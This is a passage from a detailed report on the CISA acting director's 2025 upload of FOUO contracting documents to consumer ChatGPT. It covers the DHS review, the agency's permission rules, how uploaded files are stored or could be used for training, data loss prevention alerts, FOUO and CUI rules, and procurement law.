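# Where CISA's "For Official Use Only" contract files went when uploaded to consumer ChatGPT

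## What was uploaded and what is known about it

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends federal networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattack. In the summer of 2025, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The documents were marked "for official use only" (FOUO), a label DHS puts on unclassified information too sensitive for public release. Politico revealed the uploads on January 27, 2026. A dispute followed over whether the uploads mattered and what could have happened to the files.

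Almost everything known about the documents comes from that one Politico article, which relies on four unnamed DHS officials. CISA has confirmed that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT and had permission to do so. In a statement to the press, its spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied that he uploaded FOUO documents.

### From May 2025 to February 2026

Gottumukkala was chief information officer of South Dakota until May 16, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Gottumukkala as Deputy Director*. Kristi Noem was governor there before she became Secretary of Homeland Security. CISA announced Gottumukkala as its new deputy director, citing his more than 24 years of work in information technology. The agency had no Senate-confirmed director, and he was its acting director by the end of May.

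Soon after he arrived, he got an exception to the DHS block on ChatGPT, and he uploaded the files that summer. The exact dates are disputed. CISA says he last used the tool in mid-July, but one of the officials who spoke to Politico said there were several security alerts in the first week of August.

TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to the officials who spoke to Politico, the files were contracting documents marked FOUO and none was classified. "Contracting documents" could mean a draft description of work that CISA wanted to buy, a bidder's prices, the agency's private notes on competing bids, or routine paperwork for a contract already signed. Leaking some of these would do much more harm than leaking others.

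DHS opened an internal review in August 2025 to find out whether the uploads had damaged government security or broken department policy. Two officials said Gottumukkala met with senior DHS staff to review what he had uploaded. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess any harm. Gottumukkala also met with CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material. Several people in government therefore presumably know which documents he uploaded, though the public does not.

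The press did not report the matter for about five months. Gottumukkala testified at a House oversight hearing on January 21, 2026, and Politico published its article six days later. On February 5 Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala asking him to provide, by February 19, the files, the findings of the review and an account of any attempt to have OpenAI remove the documents.

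Late on February 26, a week after that deadline, the administration removed Gottumukkala from the post, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He became director of strategic implementation at DHS headquarters, and Nick Andersen, who had led CISA's cybersecurity division, became acting director. A senior DHS official confirmed the move and praised Gottumukkala for "a remarkable job in a thankless task".

The reporting does not support the conclusion that the acting director was reassigned because of the uploads. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) mentions the ChatGPT files as one of several embarrassments, along with a failed polygraph exam and an attempt to push Costello out of his job. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* also places the move in the context of wider doubts about whether the acting director was qualified to lead the agency. Neither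 article reports that the review led to the move, and DHS described the new post as part of Noem's campaign against waste, fraud and abuse.

### What is still not public

As of early December 2026, no reply from CISA to the February letter has come to light, and no inspector general's report on the uploads or released copy of the documents or the review has either.

The Senate correspondence contains one later reference to the February inquiry. On June 11, 2026, Grassley (2026) wrote to Andersen about a different lapse, in which a contractor's employee had reportedly left CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software code. He mentioned the inquiry in passing, still referring to "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information, and did not mention an answer. This is weak evidence that he had not received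 the files and findings. He would probably have used firmer wording if he had, but a background sentence in a letter on another subject need not record every reply.

These are the main gaps:

- **Titles and contents.** No published account names a contract, a bidder or a programme.
- **Number of files.** No reliable count exists, for reasons given below.
- **Type of account.** "Public version" points to a personal account, but not to which of the Free, Plus or Pro plans, or to who set the account up.
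- **Settings.** Users could switch off the use of their chats for training, or work in Temporary Chat, a mode that OpenAI says it keeps out of chat history and training. Whether Gottumukkala did either is unknown. CISA's phrase "with DHS controls in place" does not settle it, because the agency has not said what the controls were.
- **Deletion.** He may have deleted the chats the same day, months later or never. Whether anyone in government asked OpenAI to remove the files is also unknown.
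- **Result of the review.** DHS policy, as TechRepublic describes it, calls for an inquiry into the cause and effect of such an exposure and a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. DHS has announced neither a finding nor a penalty.

The traceable evidence indicates only that Gottumukkala uploaded more than one document, not how many. Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, wrote that he reportedly uploaded "at least four" documents and linked the claim to Grassley's February letter, but the letter contains no such number. In it, Grassley asks CISA for a copy and a list of everything Gottumukkala uploaded, which suggests that Grassley did not have a count. Some online accounts credit the same figure directly to Politico, but there is no number in TechRepublic's summary of the Politico article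 or in The Independent's, *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT*.

Freestone also places the uploads "between mid-July and early August 2025". That range seems to combine CISA's date for the last use of ChatGPT with the officials' date for the alerts. The two dates come from conflicting accounts, so they cannot mark the start and end of a single period.

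### The path of an uploaded file

Nobody has published a record of where these files went. But ChatGPT handles uploaded documents in a fairly standard way, so we can follow a hypothetical one, such as a contract saved as a PDF on a government laptop.

When a user attaches a PDF to ChatGPT in a web browser and submits a request, the browser encrypts the file and sends it to OpenAI's servers. Encryption protects the file from eavesdroppers in transit, but OpenAI's servers decrypt it on arrival. An organisation such as DHS can run software on its machines or network that inspects outgoing material and raises an alert when it finds a sensitive marking. An alert alone does not prove that a transfer went through, since some systems block the file and others only report it. In this case, the officials told Politico that the documents were uploaded to ChatGPT.

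Once the upload finishes, a copy of the contract exists outside the government, and deleting the PDF from the laptop does not affect that copy. In an ordinary chat, OpenAI's servers save the file and link it to the user's account and conversation, so the user can return the next day and ask another question about it.

Before the language model receives anything from the PDF, other software extracts the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the document is short, all of its text can go into the model's input with the user's request. If it is long, the software may build a searchable index and pass along only the passages that seem relevant. Either way, the model receives a single block of text, called the prompt, containing the request and some or all of the contract.

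The model computes an answer from the prompt, one token at a time. Doing so does not change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model retains nothing from the previous turn, so when the user asks a follow-up question, the software assembles a new prompt from the earlier conversation and the document.

The answer then travels back to the browser, and OpenAI stores it with the rest of the chat. A summary of a contract can contain the price, the supplier's name and the delivery dates, so the chat text may be as sensitive as the file. Deleting only the attachment would leave that text in place.

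### Storage, training, memorisation and display

Nothing in this path exposes the contract to another ChatGPT user. That would require further steps, which press accounts of the CISA case tend to conflate. We can distinguish these steps using four terms.

*Storage*, or retention, means that OpenAI keeps the file and the chat on its computers. This happens in normal use, even if the company does nothing else with them. Storage alone is a risk because an employee with access or an intruder can read a stored file, and a court can order OpenAI to hand it over.

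*Training* means adjusting a model's weights using text. OpenAI does this in separate runs, on text it has already gathered and filtered. Answering a question about a contract does not train the model, and a chat can be stored for years without being added to a training collection.

*Memorisation* occurs when a model trained on a passage can later reproduce it word for word or nearly so. This may happen, but often it does not. Each passage changes the weights only slightly, and the model usually keeps a general pattern, such as how contracts tend to read, and loses the particular wording.

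*Display* means that text from the file appears on another user's screen. This could happen if someone's request led the model to reproduce a memorised passage. It could also happen without any training, for example if the uploader shared a link to the chat or a software fault showed one customer's conversation to another. In those cases the other person would see the stored conversation itself.

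The route through the model is a chain, and its probability can be written as one:

P(display through the model) = P(training) × P(memorisation, given training) × P(a request draws it out, given memorisation)

Each factor is at most 1, so the product is no larger than the smallest factor. If OpenAI never trained on the file, the first factor is zero, and so is the product. Storing the file carries a separate risk, which begins with the upload and does not depend on what any model learned.

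Press coverage in January 2026 blurred the steps of storage, training and exposure to other users. TechRepublic wrote that material put into the public version goes to OpenAI and may help improve responses for other users, then cited ChatGPT's more than 800 million users as grounds for concern about how quickly sensitive material could spread. The first claim fairly describes storage and possible training. But the number of users is a poor measure of spread, because their requests can bring out only what a model has memorised. The Independent went further, saying that data entered into ChatGPT can be "incorporated into prompts", potentially exposing it to nearly a billion people. An uploaded contract becomes part of the uploader's own prompt, but ChatGPT does not ordinarily insert one customer's file into another's.

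The kind of account affects how far along this chain a file can go. Consumer ChatGPT runs on a personal account, and its terms allow OpenAI to train on chats unless the user opts out. Business and government versions, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov (described in the House Budget Committee's *Open AI releases ChatGPT Gov for U.S. Government Agencies*), have separate data terms. Under those terms, OpenAI does not train on an organisation's data by default.

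## How CISA, its critics and Congress describe the uploads

CISA and the officials who spoke to Politico agree that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. They disagree about how he got it and when he stopped using the tool, and CISA has not said whether the permission covered FOUO documents. Congress has asked for records that would settle most of these questions, but outside specialists have had to judge the case without them.

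### CISA's defence

In an emailed statement responding to the Politico story, CISA's director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, wrote that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She added that the agency was committed to using AI to modernise government, in line with an executive order from President Trump. Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk, which received the statement, also reported that Gottumukkala used the chatbot under a temporary exception that some other employees had.

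The strongest defense of CISA is that its new head asked before trying a popular tool for a few weeks, at a time when the White House wanted agencies to adopt AI. He evidently used it where the department's security software could monitor his activity, since the software raised alerts. Someone trying to evade the rules would more likely have used a private phone. None of the files was classified, and nobody has produced evidence that an outsider read one.

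McCarthy defended the use of ChatGPT, but she did not defend the choice of files or say that the permission extended to FOUO documents. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of CISA, described a broader permission than the agency has claimed. In its press release, *CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, the group wrote that Gottumukkala "was authorized to upload" FOUO contracting materials. If so, much of the blame would fall on whoever approved the uploads, whereas the decision to upload those files was his if he had permission only to use the tool.

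### The officials' charge

In *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version of ChatGPT*, Politico reporter Sakellariadis wrote that three of the four officials said Gottumukkala had requested special permission from CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer. The officials accuse him of pressing for access and then abusing it.

The charge is persuasive because Gottumukkala was running CISA within weeks of arriving, and an office within the agency handled his request. Staff would have had to refuse their own boss, so their approval is poor evidence that anyone independently judged the use to be safe. He also had an alternative in DHSChat, a chatbot DHS had built for work with nonpublic data.

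CISA's statement confirms the exception, but the rest of this account is harder to check. Sakellariadis gave the officials anonymity because they feared retribution, so readers cannot tell how close each was to the events or whether any had a grievance. "Abused" is also a judgement, which could mean that Gottumukkala broke a written condition of the exception or only that he used it unwisely. Emails about the request could show whether he applied pressure, and the text of the exception could show whether he broke a condition.

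### Specialists who commented on the case

Several named specialists gave their views in early 2026, apparently working from press reports. Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, came closest to saying that the harm was small, though none said so outright. In ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026), he said that people should treat anything they enter into a public AI tool as non-private, but added that the safeguards had flagged the material, which gave the agency a chance to address the problem and reinforce training. His point about detection is fair, but how much detection reduces the harm depends on whether the files had already left when they were flagged.

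Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar, was more critical in the same article. He said contracting documents can expose suppliers, pricing and the systems an agency depends on, and that uploading them to a public service creates a point of "uncontrolled dissemination" where nobody can fully verify whether they are retained or reused. This concern applies even without proof that the files spread, because the government can no longer check for itself. Seker also found the case notable because the problem was an exception, not a lack of tools or awareness.

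Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general and president of Forward Edge-AI, made the strongest claim, telling ClearanceJobs that information placed in a commercial language model "becomes accessible to all". Nothing published about this case supports that. He also made a more careful argument, that several unclassified documents can together reveal enough to require classification at Secret or above. A reviewer who judged each file separately could miss this, which is a reason to want the full list.

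Chris Hutchins, who runs a data consultancy, told Breen in *Cybersecurity Chief's AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review* that the uploads reflected a problem of governance and workflows, "not an AI problem". He said people are less careful with sensitive material in chatbots because chatbots feel informal. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, blamed a push for AI adoption that had left out education about privacy and security. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called the uploads "a fireable offense" and demanded a public hearing.

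### Grassley's eight questions

The sharpest criticism from Congress came from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, and concerned Gottumukkala's fitness for the job more than the files. Thompson said Gottumukkala was "in over his head, if not unfit to lead", according to Hansen, and cited reports that he had failed a polygraph test, which Gottumukkala has denied.

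Grassley took no position on whether the reporting was true. In his February letter he asked Gottumukkala:

1. whether the Politico allegations were accurate, taking each in turn;
2. why he had sought permission to use the public version of ChatGPT, and on what basis he got it;
3. what "short-term and limited" meant, and how much he had actually used the tool;
4. whether he had received any guidance on the scope of his use;
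5. for a copy and a list of every document he had uploaded;
6. for the unredacted review and its findings;
7. whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents and, if not, why not;
8. whether he was still using the public version for official business, or planned to.

In his second, third and fourth questions, Grassley asked for the paperwork behind the words "permission" and "limited" in CISA's defence. He did not ask what kind of account Gottumukkala had or how it was set up, though both would affect what OpenAI could do with the files. He also did not mention the security alerts, but his definition of "records" is broad enough to include computer logs, so a full reply might have included the alerts anyway.

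### What DHS rules allowed

DHS first let its staff use commercial chatbots under a memo that Eric Hysen, then its chief information officer, signed in October 2023. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, the memo provided for a list of conditionally approved tools "for use on open-source information only", meaning publicly available information. ChatGPT was one of those tools. Hysen suggested using them for first drafts, research on public information and preparation for meetings.

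To use the approved tools, employees needed their supervisor's permission, had to complete training and were told in the memo to protect department data, MeriTalk reported at the time. Before approving a tool, DHS examined its security, legal and privacy implications, and terms of service. The limit on what staff could enter was still in place more than a year later, when Boyce (2024) wrote in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* that employees could use ChatGPT and similar products "on publicly available information only". Boyce, who headed the department's AI Corps, was announcing DHSChat, which staff could use with nonpublic data.

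In May 2025, DHS revoked its approval of the commercial tools. The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, passed the new policy on to its members in late June. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) says that members had to immediately stop using commercial chatbots for work and cancel any subscriptions. From then on, DHS employees could use ChatGPT at work only under an individual exception. Gottumukkala got his exception at about the time DHS withdrew access from nearly everyone else.

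### Whether the permission covered the documents

None of these general rules allowed an employee to put a FOUO document into consumer ChatGPT. Even under the more permissive 2023 rules, a trained employee with a supervisor's approval could upload a published request for bids but not an internal FOUO paper about the same purchase. The exception covered Gottumukkala's files only if it gave him more freedom than ordinary staff had before the ban.

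The exception may have allowed the uploads. The approval that DHS revoked limited ChatGPT use to public information, but a new exception could have had different terms. If CISA's information office agreed in writing that he could test ChatGPT on real contracting papers, he acted within his permission, and the remaining question is whether that office had the power to agree. CISA has never said that the exception was that broad, though that would have been the most direct answer to the story. Its silence is only weak evidence that the exception was narrower, since agencies often say little about matters under review.

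The exception may also have unblocked the website without mentioning types of information, in which case the ordinary rules for handling FOUO material would still have applied. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats access and content separately. An HHS privacy assessment describes making ChatGPT available across all the department's divisions, but HHS rules prohibit staff from entering procurement-sensitive information or Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), the government-wide category meant to replace labels such as FOUO. Freestone drew the same distinction in discussing CISA, saying that approving a tool is not the same as governing everything people do with it.

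On the public evidence, then, CISA has established that Gottumukkala could open ChatGPT. It has not established that he could upload these documents.

### What "DHS controls" could mean

McCarthy's phrase could refer to several quite different safeguards, and they would have protected the files to different degrees.

| Possible control | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Training and signed rules | Tell the user what to keep out of the chatbot | Stop a user who ignored or misread them |
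| Limits in the exception | Set an end date or restrict the tasks | Undo an upload made before the end date |
| Sensors on outgoing files | Detect a marked document and perhaps block it | Retrieve a document that had reached OpenAI |
| Account settings | Opt out of training | Keep the file off OpenAI's servers |
| A government contract with OpenAI | Restrict what the company did with the data | Protect files in a personal account outside the contract |

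DHS had relied heavily on training and signed rules. In 2023 Hysen said the department was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing 'good interest' in using public generative AI tools*. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that the department's inspector general later found its oversight of commercial AI tools insufficient, even though staff had to sign rules of behaviour and complete training. By the summer of 2025 DHS also had technical controls. It blocked ChatGPT by default, and its software flagged Gottumukkala's uploads.

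The phrase cannot mean that DHS controlled the files after they reached OpenAI, because the department's sensors and blocks work only on its own machines and networks. Once the files were at OpenAI, their protection would depend on the account settings and OpenAI's terms.

### What the alerts show

Data loss prevention software looks for sensitive material leaving an organisation. One kind runs on the employee's laptop and reads a file before the browser encrypts it. Another runs at a gateway between the office network and the internet. The gateway can read encrypted web traffic only if the organisation has set up its laptops to trust it. It can then decrypt the traffic, inspect it and re-encrypt it before sending it on.

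The software extracts the file's text and compares it with a set of rules. A rule might search for the words "For Official Use Only" in a footer, or for a sensitivity label in the file's hidden properties. Labels make this much easier, and CISA's *TIC 3.0 Security Capabilities Catalog* (2023), which gives guidance on protecting federal internet connections, added data labelling to its list of protections in April 2023. The method is still crude. A rule that searches for the marking will miss an unmarked list of bidders' prices and will flag a blank form that carries the marking, so an alert doesn't show that a file's contents were harmful.

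When a file matches a rule, the software may record the event, alert security staff, warn the user or block the transfer, depending on how administrators have configured it. Guidance for security staff treats detection and prevention as different functions. An online copy of CISA's wording, myctrl.tools' *3.PEP.FI.DLPRE*, describes data loss prevention as technology that can "detect" data leaving an agency, whether maliciously or accidentally. The Secure Controls Framework's *Prevent Unauthorized Exfiltration* has a separate entry for automated mechanisms that prevent exfiltration.

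The alerts alone cannot show whether Gottumukkala's files got out. Sakellariadis wrote that the alerts are "meant to stop" theft or unintentional disclosure, but that describes only their purpose. Apart from the officials' word, the better evidence that the files got out is that senior DHS staff assessed the possible harm. They would have had much less to assess if the software had blocked every file, and CISA has not said that the software blocked any.

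One plausible explanation is that administrators unblocked ChatGPT for Gottumukkala but left the file sensors on, set to report uploads without blocking them. That would fit both CISA's "controls" and the officials' account of repeated warnings, but nobody has published the settings. The number of files could not be inferred from the number of warnings, because one document can match two rules and a user may try the same upload more than once.

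### Mid-July or early August

CISA says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but the alerts date from the first week of August. The gap is only two or three weeks, but it could determine whether the exception covered all of Gottumukkala's use.

Both dates could be right. Some security systems check stored records later, and an analyst may not open a case until days or weeks after a transfer, so uploads from July could have produced alerts dated August. It is also possible that CISA gave the date of his last use *under the exception* and that he used the tool again afterwards. That would be much worse for him, because the permission would not cover the later uploads. Or one side may have the date wrong. The officials were recalling events from more than five months earlier. CISA could presumably check its logs, but it had a reputation to protect.

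The DHS review began in August, which fits either explanation, because alerts that month could have prompted it whether the uploads happened in July or August.

A few ordinary records would probably settle the question. The sensor's log should show when each transfer happened, when the alert went out, which file triggered it and whether the software blocked the transfer. Gateway logs, if DHS kept them, would show when the laptop connected to ChatGPT and how much data it sent. The exception should have a start date and perhaps an end date, and there should be a record of when administrators restored the block. The chat history in Gottumukkala's account could confirm the dates, unless he deleted it or used Temporary Chat. DHS could obtain everything except the chat history without asking OpenAI.

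### Where the accounts part

The factual disagreements are about what the exception permitted, how Gottumukkala obtained it, which files reached OpenAI and when. The government almost certainly has, or once had, documents that answer these questions.

Even if DHS released everything, legal questions would remain about whether CISA's information office could waive a department-wide restriction for the head of its own agency, and whether OpenAI could properly receive FOUO material. DHS limits such information to people who need it for authorised government work. The answers may also depend on what was in the contracting papers. If they included source selection information, the non-public material an agency prepares to evaluate competing bids, procurement law restricts its disclosure, and permission to use a chatbot would not by itself have lifted that restriction.

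## Why unclassified contract documents can still be off limits

A document is unclassified if nobody has classified it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret on national security grounds. Officials may still be barred from making it public or giving it to a company. DHS has its own handling rules for anything marked FOUO, and employees who break them risk discipline. Several federal laws also protect particular contents, such as a bidder's prices, even if the page is unmarked. Some of those laws carry fines or prison terms.

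### The DHS rules for FOUO documents

DHS issued its FOUO rules in May 2004 as Management Directive 11042 and revised them in January 2005 as 11042.1. The original, *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), defined FOUO as sensitive unclassified information, "not otherwise categorized by statute or regulation", whose unauthorised disclosure could harm someone's privacy or welfare, federal programmes, or other operations essential to the national interest. Several of the eleven types it listed could turn up in a CISA contract file, including information that could be sold for profit, inventories of computer systems and their software versions, and assessments of how secure a system is.

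People do not need a security clearance to see FOUO material, but they must need the specific information to perform or assist in authorised government work, a requirement known as need-to-know. Whoever holds the document decides whether a recipient meets this requirement. Holders who are unsure ask a supervisor or the document's originator, though an acting director has few supervisors to ask.

The rules for sending FOUO material are looser than those for classified material. DHS asked staff to encrypt FOUO email or use a secure system, but allowed ordinary email when that was impractical. Staff could also fax documents or send them by First Class Mail. They could not post FOUO material on a public website or send it to a personal email account. Any computer system that stored it needed certification and accreditation under federal and DHS standards.

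The 2004 text does not mention any service like a chatbot, so applying it to ChatGPT requires an analogy. The closest match is the ban on personal email accounts. A personal ChatGPT account, like a personal email account, puts a government document on a company's servers under one individual's login. The accreditation rule also points against the uploads, because nothing published suggests that DHS had accredited consumer ChatGPT to hold FOUO files. DHS did tolerate ordinary email, which also leaves copies on outside servers, but it did so as a way to reach a recipient with a need to know, and it still banned personal accounts.

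Employees who learn of or suspect a disclosure must report it to the originator and the local security official by the next working day. Under the 2004 text, a security official would open the kind of inquiry that TechRepublic describes "at the request of the originator", not automatically. At CISA, the originator of a contract document probably worked for the acting director and might have hesitated to ask for an inquiry into him. The August 2025 review involved senior officials from DHS headquarters, so it may not have depended on a subordinate's request.

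### Whether those rules applied in 2025

The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps an archive of government secrecy policies, lists the 2004 directive as superseded by a version dated January 5, 2005. The best-documented change concerned non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy News' *DHS* (2005) reported that DHS stopped requiring its employees to sign one after unions objected to a clause allowing inspections "at any time or place". Contractors and consultants still had to sign, according to Government Executive (2005). The revision kept the definition of FOUO, the need-to-know test, and the bans on public websites and personal email accounts. The inquiry also seems to remain part of the policy, since TechRepublic's 2026 description of current policy closely follows the 2004 wording.

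It is less certain that 11042.1 was still in force when Gottumukkala uploaded the files. DHS's web page *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015) shows that the department was still publishing the directive ten years after the revision. In June 2023, the department acknowledged in *Homeland Security Acquisition Regulation; Safeguarding of Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) that some policies on its website predated the CUI system. It said they would stay there until it finished their replacements, and that contractors had to comply with them in the meantime.

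DHS may have replaced the directive after that. It had reported its CUI policy as complete by the end of September 2024, according to the *Annual Report to the President of the United States* from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees CUI. But the policy did not end the use of FOUO across the department. The Coast Guard did not tell its members to stop marking new documents FOUO until July 20, 2026 (Barido, 2026, *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information*). It adopted the Defense Department's CUI policy, which would be odd if it were already following a DHS one. The FOUO rules most likely still governed FOUO documents at CISA in the summer of 2025, though a published rescission date could change that conclusion.

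### How CUI differs from FOUO

By 2008 federal agencies were using more than 100 markings for sensitive unclassified information. President Obama created the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) system by executive order in November 2010 to replace them with one set of categories, and the National Archives issued the detailed regulation in 2016.

FOUO and CUI are defined differently. DHS used FOUO for sensitive information that no statute or regulation already covered, while CUI includes only information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An office therefore cannot automatically relabel FOUO documents as CUI. The Defense Department no longer recognises FOUO as a valid marking, and the DoD CUI Program's *For Official Use Only (FOUO)* page states that not all old FOUO documents are CUI.

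Sensitive contracting papers would usually qualify as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives' *CUI Category* series has an entry for source selection information and another for general procurement, which covers cost or pricing data, contract information and labour rates. If Gottumukkala's files contained any of this, their contents probably made them CUI despite the old marking. A blank template marked FOUO would probably not be CUI.

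DHS was only partway through the change. For the year ending in September 2024, it reported to ISOO that its policy and physical safeguards were complete, but it gave "TBD" as the completion date for its information system safeguards, which had been due by December 31, 2021. Other agencies were also late, and only 41 percent had finished their system safeguards. Some officials had resisted the whole programme. INSA (2022), an association for the intelligence and national security community, says that John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, asked the president in December 2020 to rescind the executive order. Ratcliffe called the system "vastly overcomplicated" and put its cost to the intelligence agencies alone at more than $1 billion.

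In a notice dated March 30, 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. The notice came months after Gottumukkala's uploads, so he could not have violated it. But Michael Thomas, ISOO's director, presented it as guidance on the 2016 regulation, which was in force in 2025. On that reading, officials already had the duty the notice described. The need for a notice may suggest that the duty wasn't obvious, which helps explain an honest mistake but doesn't change what the regulation required.

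### What a FOUO marking does under FOIA

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and an agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A FOUO marking is not an exemption. DHS told staff in its 2004 directive to review requests for FOUO documents case by case, as they would any other request. A FOIA officer who found nothing sensitive in a marked document could release it in full.

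Exemption 4, one of the two exemptions that matter most for contracts, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside party. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption has no fixed end date, so it can protect a price for years, but it no longer applies once the company publishes that price.

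Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include drafts and recommendations that officials write before making a decision, and their protection lasts up to 25 years. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court recognised a narrower protection for commercial information that the government itself produces while preparing to award a contract. This narrower protection ends when the government awards the contract or withdraws the offer.

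FOIA's exemptions let an agency withhold certain records, but FOIA sets no penalty for an employee who reveals them. Gottumukkala therefore could not have violated exemption 4 or 5 by uploading a file, and any prohibition on the upload has to come from another law.

### Laws that punish disclosure

The Procurement Integrity Act is the most specific. Under 41 U.S.C. 2102, an official violates it if all of the following are true:

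- the information is source selection information, or non-public bid or proposal information from a contractor;
- the official had access to it through the job;
- the official knowingly disclosed it;
- the agency had not yet awarded the contract in question.

Congress defined source selection information as a list of ten items, including proposed prices, plans for evaluating bids, technical evaluations and rankings of competitors. The first nine qualify even if unmarked. The tenth covers other material, but only if the agency decides that disclosure would jeopardise the purchase and marks the document as source selection information. A "For Official Use Only" label would not meet that marking requirement.

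The penalties in 41 U.S.C. 2105 depend on motive. An official who trades the information for something of value, or discloses it to give someone a competitive advantage, faces up to five years in prison. Disclosure without such a motive is not a crime under this Act, but the Attorney General can still sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, plus twice any payment the official received. The agency can also discipline the official or cancel the purchase. Nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala was paid or wanted to help a bidder, so a criminal penalty seems unlikely.

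The Act does not restrict giving information to people the agency has authorised to receive it. Under section 3.104-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, that authorisation comes from the agency head or the contracting officer. The exception cited in CISA's defence reportedly came from its information office, which is neither. Because CISA is part of DHS, the "agency head" would ordinarily be the Secretary of Homeland Security or her delegate. Even if the exception allowed the uploads under DHS computer policy, it may not have counted as authorisation under procurement law.

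The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, protects companies' information without a time limit. It is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential financial data learned on the job "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". A convicted employee loses the job and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law. Informal permission to use a website almost certainly would not meet that requirement.

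In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR, and during fiscal year 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the rules, issued model replacements for each part that agencies could use until formal rulemaking. FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), published in June, is one of twelve proposed rules that would make the rewrite permanent. It covers part 2, which defines source selection information, and does not list that definition among those to be deleted, revised or moved. It does not cover part 3, which contains section 3.104-4, so that section's number could change. The wording that bound DHS buyers in July 2025 depends on whether the department had adopted the replacement for part 3 by then. The FAR Council cannot amend a statute, so the rewrite does not affect sections 2102 and 2105.

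### Four invented documents

Suppose CISA wants to buy a service that monitors federal networks for intrusions. Its staff estimate the cost at $14 million. Three companies submit proposals, an evaluator scores them, and CISA signs a contract with one of them on September 15. Every document is marked FOUO.

| Document | Protection before September 15 | Protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate | Exemption 5; the Procurement Integrity Act if the agency has designated and marked it as source selection information | Perhaps exemption 5, if it reveals deliberations, for up to 25 years |
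| Evaluator's scoring sheet | Procurement Integrity Act, marked or not; exemption 5 | Exemption 5 for up to 25 years; Trade Secrets Act for any company secrets it quotes |
| Bidder's price proposal | Procurement Integrity Act; Trade Secrets Act; exemption 4 | Trade Secrets Act and exemption 4 for as long as the prices stay confidential |
| Signed contract | Does not exist yet | Trade Secrets Act and exemption 4 for confidential company details only |

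The cost estimate has the weakest legal protection of the first three. It is not one of the nine items that the Procurement Integrity Act protects automatically. If the staff wrote only "FOUO" on it, a prosecutor or civil lawyer would have to argue that it was part of a protected evaluation. If the estimate leaked before the award, a bidder that had planned to ask for $12.6 million might raise its price to $13.9 million, and taxpayers would pay $1.3 million more for the same service. After the award, the estimate loses most of its value unless CISA plans to use it again for a similar purchase.

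The scoring sheet is the clearest case, because technical evaluations are on the statutory list. Soon after the award, a losing bidder can learn some of its contents by asking for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the main weaknesses of the bidder's proposal and gives the bidder's rating and the winner's. The agency is not allowed to go through the competing proposals point by point, so most of the sheet stays private.

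The price proposal stays protected longest. A losing bidder may use the same labour rates in next year's competition, and a rival who knew those rates could undercut its bid. Another statute, 41 U.S.C. 4702, bars agencies from releasing competitive proposals under FOIA unless they become part of the contract. The winner's proposal may therefore lose that extra protection on September 15, while the two losing proposals keep it.

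Most of the signed contract would be public on request, and the government publishes the total value of most contracts. The sensitive parts might be a technical appendix, individual prices or a description of CISA's defences. The FOUO marking would stay on the document until the originator or a responsible manager removed it, even if nothing in the file still needed protecting.

We could learn a great deal about the real files from their titles and the contracts' award dates. Uploading an evaluation in July for a contract awarded in September would raise a question under the Procurement Integrity Act, but uploading it after the award would not.

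### Whether an upload is a disclosure

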